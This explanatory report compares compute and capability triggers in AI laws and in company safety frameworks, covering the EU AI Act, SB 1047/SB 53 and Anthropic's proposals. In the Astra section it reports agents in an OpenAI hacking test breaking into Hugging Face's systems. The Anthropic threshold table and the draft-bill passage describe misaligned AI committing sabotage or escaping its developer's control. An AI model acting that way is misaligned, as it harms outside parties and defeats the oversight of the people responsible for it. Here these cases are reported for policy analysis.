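# Capability triggers and compute triggers in frontier AI companies' safety policies

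## What is the difference between a compute trigger and a capability trigger?

A safety framework is a company's published policy for severe risks from its AI models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the files that contain it. The European Union and three American states have also passed laws on the same small group of highly capable models.

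A trigger is the condition that brings a safety rule into effect. A compute trigger is met when the computation used to train a model passes a stated amount. A capability trigger is met when someone judges that a model can do a stated dangerous thing. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute triggers and the three companies capability triggers, partly because they disagree about how to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and partly because they have been settling different questions. The companies' statements about compute are hard to follow unless the reader keeps those questions separate.

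### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed, but the laws use the total. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times that.

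For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

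For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the calculation gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it gives 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26.

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers working out whether the EU's AI law covers them. Its worked examples show that the amount of text matters as much as the size of the model. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while one six times its size took 7.5 × 10^22 to train on 3.3 trillion. Developers may also calculate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One model in the guidelines took 370,000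 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which at half of peak speed gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips a little over three weeks.

The compute count is less exact than it looks because someone has to decide what to include. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only taught the staff something. When a developer uses distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, the compute used to produce the outputs counts if they are not public, but the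 compute used to train the stronger model does not. The count therefore leaves out the source of much of the smaller model's ability. The Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30%.

### Which models a rule covers, and when safeguards are due

A trigger can serve as a scope rule, which sets which developers or models a law or policy covers, or as a safeguard rule, which sets when stronger protections are required.

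Suppose a company trains the 500-billion-parameter model above, using about 10^26 FLOP, after removing nearly everything about microbiology from the training text. The model writes software as well as any on the market, but testers spend weeks trying to get useful help with a pathogen from it and fail. Suppose also that a law requires developers to report to a regulator on every model above 10^25 FLOP, while the company's own policy requires extra security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company must report to the regulator because the model used about ten times the law's compute threshold, but its policy doesn't require extra security because testers didn't find that capability. If the company later fine-tunes the model on a modest collection of virology papers, its total training compute will barely increase, but the policy may well require the extra security.

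Either kind of trigger can determine what a law covers or which safeguards it requires. A legislature could require a fixed level of security for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or limit a law's scope to models that show a given capability in testing. A company can therefore reject compute as a measure of danger and still consistently accept it as a way to decide who has to file reports.

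Lawmakers chose compute as a trigger because a developer can know the amount before training ends, and because models trained with more compute have on average been more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason is that compute makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

### The EU's line at 10^25

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a compute trigger in force. It has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The lower tier covers, roughly, models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", a legal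 term for risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and could do significant harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The EU AI Act defines the legal category by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. A recital reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

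The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, since they have to plan and reserve the chips by then anyway. A developer who expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and the method behind it, but one who expects to stay below it must keep tracking the total. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model above is in this second position, because another 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning and synthetic data would bring the model up to the threshold.

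Four further duties follow. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

Developers of open-source models in the upper tier lose the exemptions that apply in the lower tier. The compute threshold mainly determines who must assess risks, and the Commission then expects mitigations proportionate to the risks the developer finds. However, every model in the upper tier must have adequate cybersecurity, regardless of the assessment's results.

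A developer can contest the classification under *Article 52*, which, in the European Commission's text, lets it argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite the compute. The developer bears the burden of proof. The obvious evidence is benchmark results, actual or forecast, that put the model well behind the leaders, and the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still poses the risks that make them necessary. The developer's duties continue after it files its arguments and end only when the Commission informs it that it accepts them. The model without microbiology would probably stay in the upper tier, since it matches the leading models at everything else.

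The compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it, but the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was among the most advanced in 2024 could therefore have a reasonable case for exemption a few years later.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges that the model is as capable as the leading models or has a comparable impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria it lists include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The developer's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation lets the EU decide which models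 to cover partly by capability, but it requires an official decision for each model, whereas the compute presumption applies without one.

Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold has been disputed for most of the time the rule has applied. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one, and the Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that left the threshold unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained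 in a press statement carried by Euronews (2025) that this was a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. In late November the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the Commission's website, which dates from 27 July and incorporates the Omnibus amendments. Ignoring the threshold has become riskier, though, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them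 and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

### A capability trigger in a company policy

Company policies are worded quite differently. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The threshold included no FLOP figure. The policy required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse for a model that reached it.

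Applying a capability trigger takes judgement at every step. Testers can put dangerous questions to the model and have specialists mark the answers, or compare how far novices get on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. Someone then has to decide how much help counts as significant. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a capability trigger depends on doing it well. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but testers need a model to test, so their results come late in training or after it.

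Thorough tests take weeks of skilled work, so a developer also needs a way to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to be tested again. Raw FLOP is a weak guide because training methods improve, and the same compute produces a more capable model each year. The usual correction is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with 3 times the compute, using methods 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, while the raw count only triples. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses effective compute as one alternative to the raw count, alongside risk estimates and capability evaluations. But efficiency gains can't be measured directly. The developer has to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance, and the answer can vary with the task.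 The thresholds in the EU and the three American states all use the raw count.

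## What makes the three companies' safety policies take effect?

All three policies take effect when the company concludes from tests that a model has a listed dangerous capability, or that it can't rule the capability out. None requires a safeguard at a given amount of compute. Early versions used compute, but only to decide when to test again.

### Compute as a test schedule

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. If a company trained a model with 9 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, OpenAI's rule would have called for three rounds of tests along the way, at 2, 4 and 8 times, and the other two rules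 for one round each. Reaching a threshold required the company only to run tests, and whether it needed new safeguards depended on the results.

Anthropic's tests were also supposed to show that a model would stay short of the danger level even with 6 times the effective compute, a margin that would more than cover the gap until the next round of tests. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that in the first year its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this margin, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the 6-times figure and lengthened a separate testing interval, meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of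 testing well. The 4-times rule lasted until version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026, and Anthropic's announcement of that version gives no reason for dropping it.

The other two companies dropped their intervals in 2025, Google DeepMind in February and OpenAI in April. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that reasoning advances can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It was explaining why it needed faster tests and didn't mention the doubling rule, but the remark counts against any schedule tied to training. Effective compute should in principle include such gains, but a developer has usually already tested the model by the time it can estimate them.

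Google DeepMind still considers model size, but only as one of several factors in deciding whether a model needs testing again, under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026). The framework lists Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and Tracked Capability Levels, which the company monitors. It also sets alert thresholds, which are test results that show a model is approaching a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company assesses it more closely and has some time to prepare.

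### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines a High level, where a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical level, where a model creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can fully engineer a threat without human intervention.

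OpenAI may develop a model at the High level under suitable security controls, but can't release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so in all three categories it must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

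OpenAI's rules on which models to test contain no FLOP figure. They cover new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what OpenAI's systems can do, and major changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing the model's parameters. They also cover minor updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, which a compute threshold could easily miss.

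### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

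A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI responded by tightening its security controls and pausing only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them. A separate incident, which did not involve Astra, led to a longer pause. Agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI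 said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads remained paused, though some training and testing already met the new requirements. It also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave Astra its first Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another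 that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a well-defended operating system.

These results are alarming, but they come from a browser and an operating system. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far these results generalised. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

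OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI only slowed development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the slowdown would last until the right safeguards were in place, "as required" by the framework.

OpenAI has two possible defences. It didn't formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, so the rule arguably didn't apply in August. The rule also requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards, which it was doing during those weeks. Neither defence is fully convincing. A developer that waits for certainty before halting will keep building the model while it knows least about the danger. And the rule requires the company to specify safeguards before continuing development, but OpenAI did both at the same time. The capability finding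 did delay the model and bring in stronger protections, at considerable cost to the company, but OpenAI decided how much of the work had to stop.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four "capability or usage" thresholds. For each one, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. The table refers to ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Its safeguards include automatic filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's parameters.

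| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. | Maintain ASL-3 safeguards or better. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. |
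| **New chemical or biological weapons.** A well-funded team can use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. | Extend the safeguards to more uses and brief policymakers on the most worrying routes. | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers too. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A heavily relied-on system with access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk. | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage. |
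| **Automated research.** AI can replace Anthropic's researchers, or is dramatically speeding up AI progress. | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish findings with outside review. | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves. |

The word "usage" is there because of the third threshold. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can do little harm inside a sealed test environment, but it could do a great deal if engineers relied on it to write the code that trains its successor. The company can therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training anything.

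Anthropic applies the thresholds to individual models in the documents it publishes with them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the first biological threshold but not the second, "with some uncertainty". It released the general-use version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. If it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an extra analysis. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. These requirements, which depend on fixed time limits and Anthropic's own judgement, have replaced the 4-times rule.

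### When a threshold is hard to call

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for weapons but could no longer rule this out, so it put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its safety policy and wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

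Automated research was also hard to assess. Earlier that month, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling out that the model had reached it required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

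Precaution deals with this problem as long as the safeguards aren't too burdensome, as Anthropic says was the case with ASL-3. Much stronger safeguards might be. In the previous version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped that unconditional promise because, Anthropic argued, if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now commits to its own plans whatever others do, but says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

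Some critics called this a broken promise, because Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as a firm commitment. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee who had argued for the change, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected people to be upset. He argued that the policy had always allowed revision, and that Anthropic had specifically warned in it that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that the policy was more binding. Researchers at GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep.

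The critics have a point that crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences. Under the old policy, Anthropic then had to have adequate safeguards or stop. Under version 3.4, crossing one leads to planned work and public reporting, and Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations: when it has a clear lead in building models that meet the automated-research threshold, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It remains free to pause at any other time.

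### A threshold met by forecast

In Anthropic's policy, effective compute now appears only in a footnote to the automated-research threshold. Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress could speed up to twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate sustained without such help.

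The footnote explains doubling as fitting two years' progress into one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, that means growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). The figure is only an illustration, because the threshold refers to the models' overall capabilities. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so doubling its pace simply by buying more chips wouldn't meet the threshold.

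OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires much faster progress. One way a model can reach it is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its lower threshold is already disputed. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the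 threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published material that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document stating that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Using a forecast makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already done. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October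 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

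## What has Anthropic asked lawmakers to use, from SB 1047 to 2026?

Anthropic has consistently asked lawmakers to use compute and money to decide which developers a law covers, and capability tests to decide what those developers must do. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted companies to write those tests into their own plans. In 2026 it also proposed letting the government block dangerous models. It kept a compute threshold for deciding which developers the law would cover, but set it at one-tenth of the previous level.

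### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The bill would also have created a state body to oversee models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

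By the summer of 2024 the bill covered only models that both used more than 10^26 FLOP in training and cost more than $100 million to train. At the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million hours of chip time. The bill would cover a model trained with that much chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of about $114 million, but not at $1 an hour, when the same run would cost about $57 million.

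These figures determined only which models SB 1047 covered. The safeguards a covered model needed depended on the risk it posed, so even this bill didn't tie a particular safeguard to a particular amount of compute.

An earlier version of the bill also used capability to determine which models it covered. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, that version covered models below 10^26 FLOP, as well as those above it, if their developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could claim an exemption by determining that its model wasn't capable of causing massive harm. The final bill contained neither provision.

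### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it didn't support SB 1047 as it stood, but would if the legislature made certain changes, which the letter listed. Anthropic praised the safety frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted for testing each generation of models for dangerous capabilities. It wanted the law to require such a plan from every covered developer, but wrote that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it".

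Anthropic's reason was that a state agency with no experience of building these models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. The company proposed that the state should punish developers that failed to publish a plan or lied about it. Otherwise, the state should act before harm occurred only if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share liability. Under this proposal, capability thresholds would have entered the law only through plans that developers wrote themselves.

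Anthropic left the compute and cost thresholds in place. It asked that an existing state agency be allowed to raise them, to "further narrow the scope of covered models" as people learned more about the risks. It didn't ask that the agency be allowed to lower them, or to add a cheap model that showed alarming capabilities in tests.

Anthropic also proposed that a fine-tuned version of a covered model should count as a new model if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Since every covered model cost more than $100 million, 10% would always have been the greater figure. A company could have spent nearly $100 million fine-tuning someone else's $1 billion model without creating a new covered model. Anthropic wanted to confine the duties to well-resourced companies, and it noted that such heavy fine-tuning was rare. But a cost test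 misses cheap changes that matter. Fine-tuning a model on a small collection of virology papers would have cost far too little to count, whatever the model could do afterwards. The legislature instead passed a test with a flat $10 million threshold and a compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

In August, the legislature dropped the bill's proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on behalf of Anthropic (2024) that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. In two sentences on scope, he wrote that the thresholds had been "extensively debated", but that the bill clearly focused on models that took substantial resources to develop, so it would affect Anthropic and other large developers and mostly exempt smaller ones.

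Amodei also said that any law on these models needed to require transparency about safety practices, create incentives to make those practices effective, and cause as little collateral damage as possible. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once the industry knew what worked.

Anthropic accepted the compute threshold because it spared small companies, and praised capability testing as a way to manage risk. These positions leave a gap, because a small developer with a dangerous model would have had no duties under the bill. Anthropic did not ask in either letter for a capability trigger to replace the threshold, or argue that compute measures danger well.

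OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener, also on 21 August, that rules of this kind should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A different threshold wouldn't have answered that objection.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his main arguments was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wouldn't accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The California Assembly Committee on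 Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted this passage.

Newsom was right that compute can miss dangerous models, but that doesn't mean the state should leave large models unregulated. If small models can be as dangerous, the natural remedy is to cover them too, which would have put the costs of testing on the startups and academics the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Newsom himself worried about curtailing innovation. A legislature that uses compute to decide which models a law covers accepts that it will miss some dangerous ones in order to leave thousands of harmless ones alone.

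A compute threshold can miss fewer risky models if it is lower for some types of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. LawAI, a legal research group, later told the working group Newsom set up after the veto that compute was an excellent first filter and that capability evaluations were a "particularly promising complement". Under that arrangement, only developers above the compute threshold would have to find out what their models can do.

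### The 2025 proposal and SB 53

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law. According to its later post on complying with California's rules, the law would require developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks, without committing them to technical methods that might soon be out of date.

Anthropic suggested identifying the developers to be covered by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, annual revenue and spending on research and development. It gave rough figures of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, but none for compute. By including performance in evaluations, Anthropic showed that it was now willing to let capability help determine which developers were covered, though it didn't say which tests or scores to use.

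California acted first with SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed that September. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators had added capability thresholds to the bill in July, on the advice of the working group. The state doesn't set the thresholds, but a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, so a capability trigger that a company wrote for itself now has some legal force.

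This is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, although SB 53 lacks the extra liability for catastrophes. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill "appropriately focuses on large companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and exempts smaller ones that are less likely to build them. Anthropic called the 10^26 FLOP threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models.

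New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, and a commentary from Fudan University quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That helps to explain why capability thresholds entered the law through companies' own documents.

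### The 2026 framework

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking lawmakers for more than transparency. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed requiring covered developers to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results, report on their overall risk at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator and maintain a strong security programme. The framework also proposed giving a government agency some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks.

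A developer is covered if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's. Anthropic doesn't argue for this threshold at length, but says the scope reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models" and that an agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

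The framework also contains Anthropic's clearest statement on replacing the compute trigger. Anthropic writes that, over time, the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". So Anthropic regards a capability trigger for scope as a possible later step, but didn't propose one for now.

Under one option, the agency could seek fines or restrictions if an assessment found that a developer's models still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with their safeguards in place. The amount of compute used would not be enough on its own to justify either action.

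### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas "into legislative language" and had been shared with a few congressional offices that had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

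Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would examine the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

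Cimino said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The draft would therefore tie safeguards to capability, but it would apply at a much later stage than Anthropic's own policy, under which the company adopted ASL-3 as a precaution. Commerce would have to show that serious harm was imminent, and a test result showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen isn't evidence that anyone is about to use it that way.

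Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The draft was meant to turn the June framework into legislation, but it was weaker on this point than the framework, which had proposed standards for evaluators and suggested exploring a licensing system. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on security and automated research. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said the harm thresholds, which came from California law, probably needed another look.

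### Is 10^25 too low?

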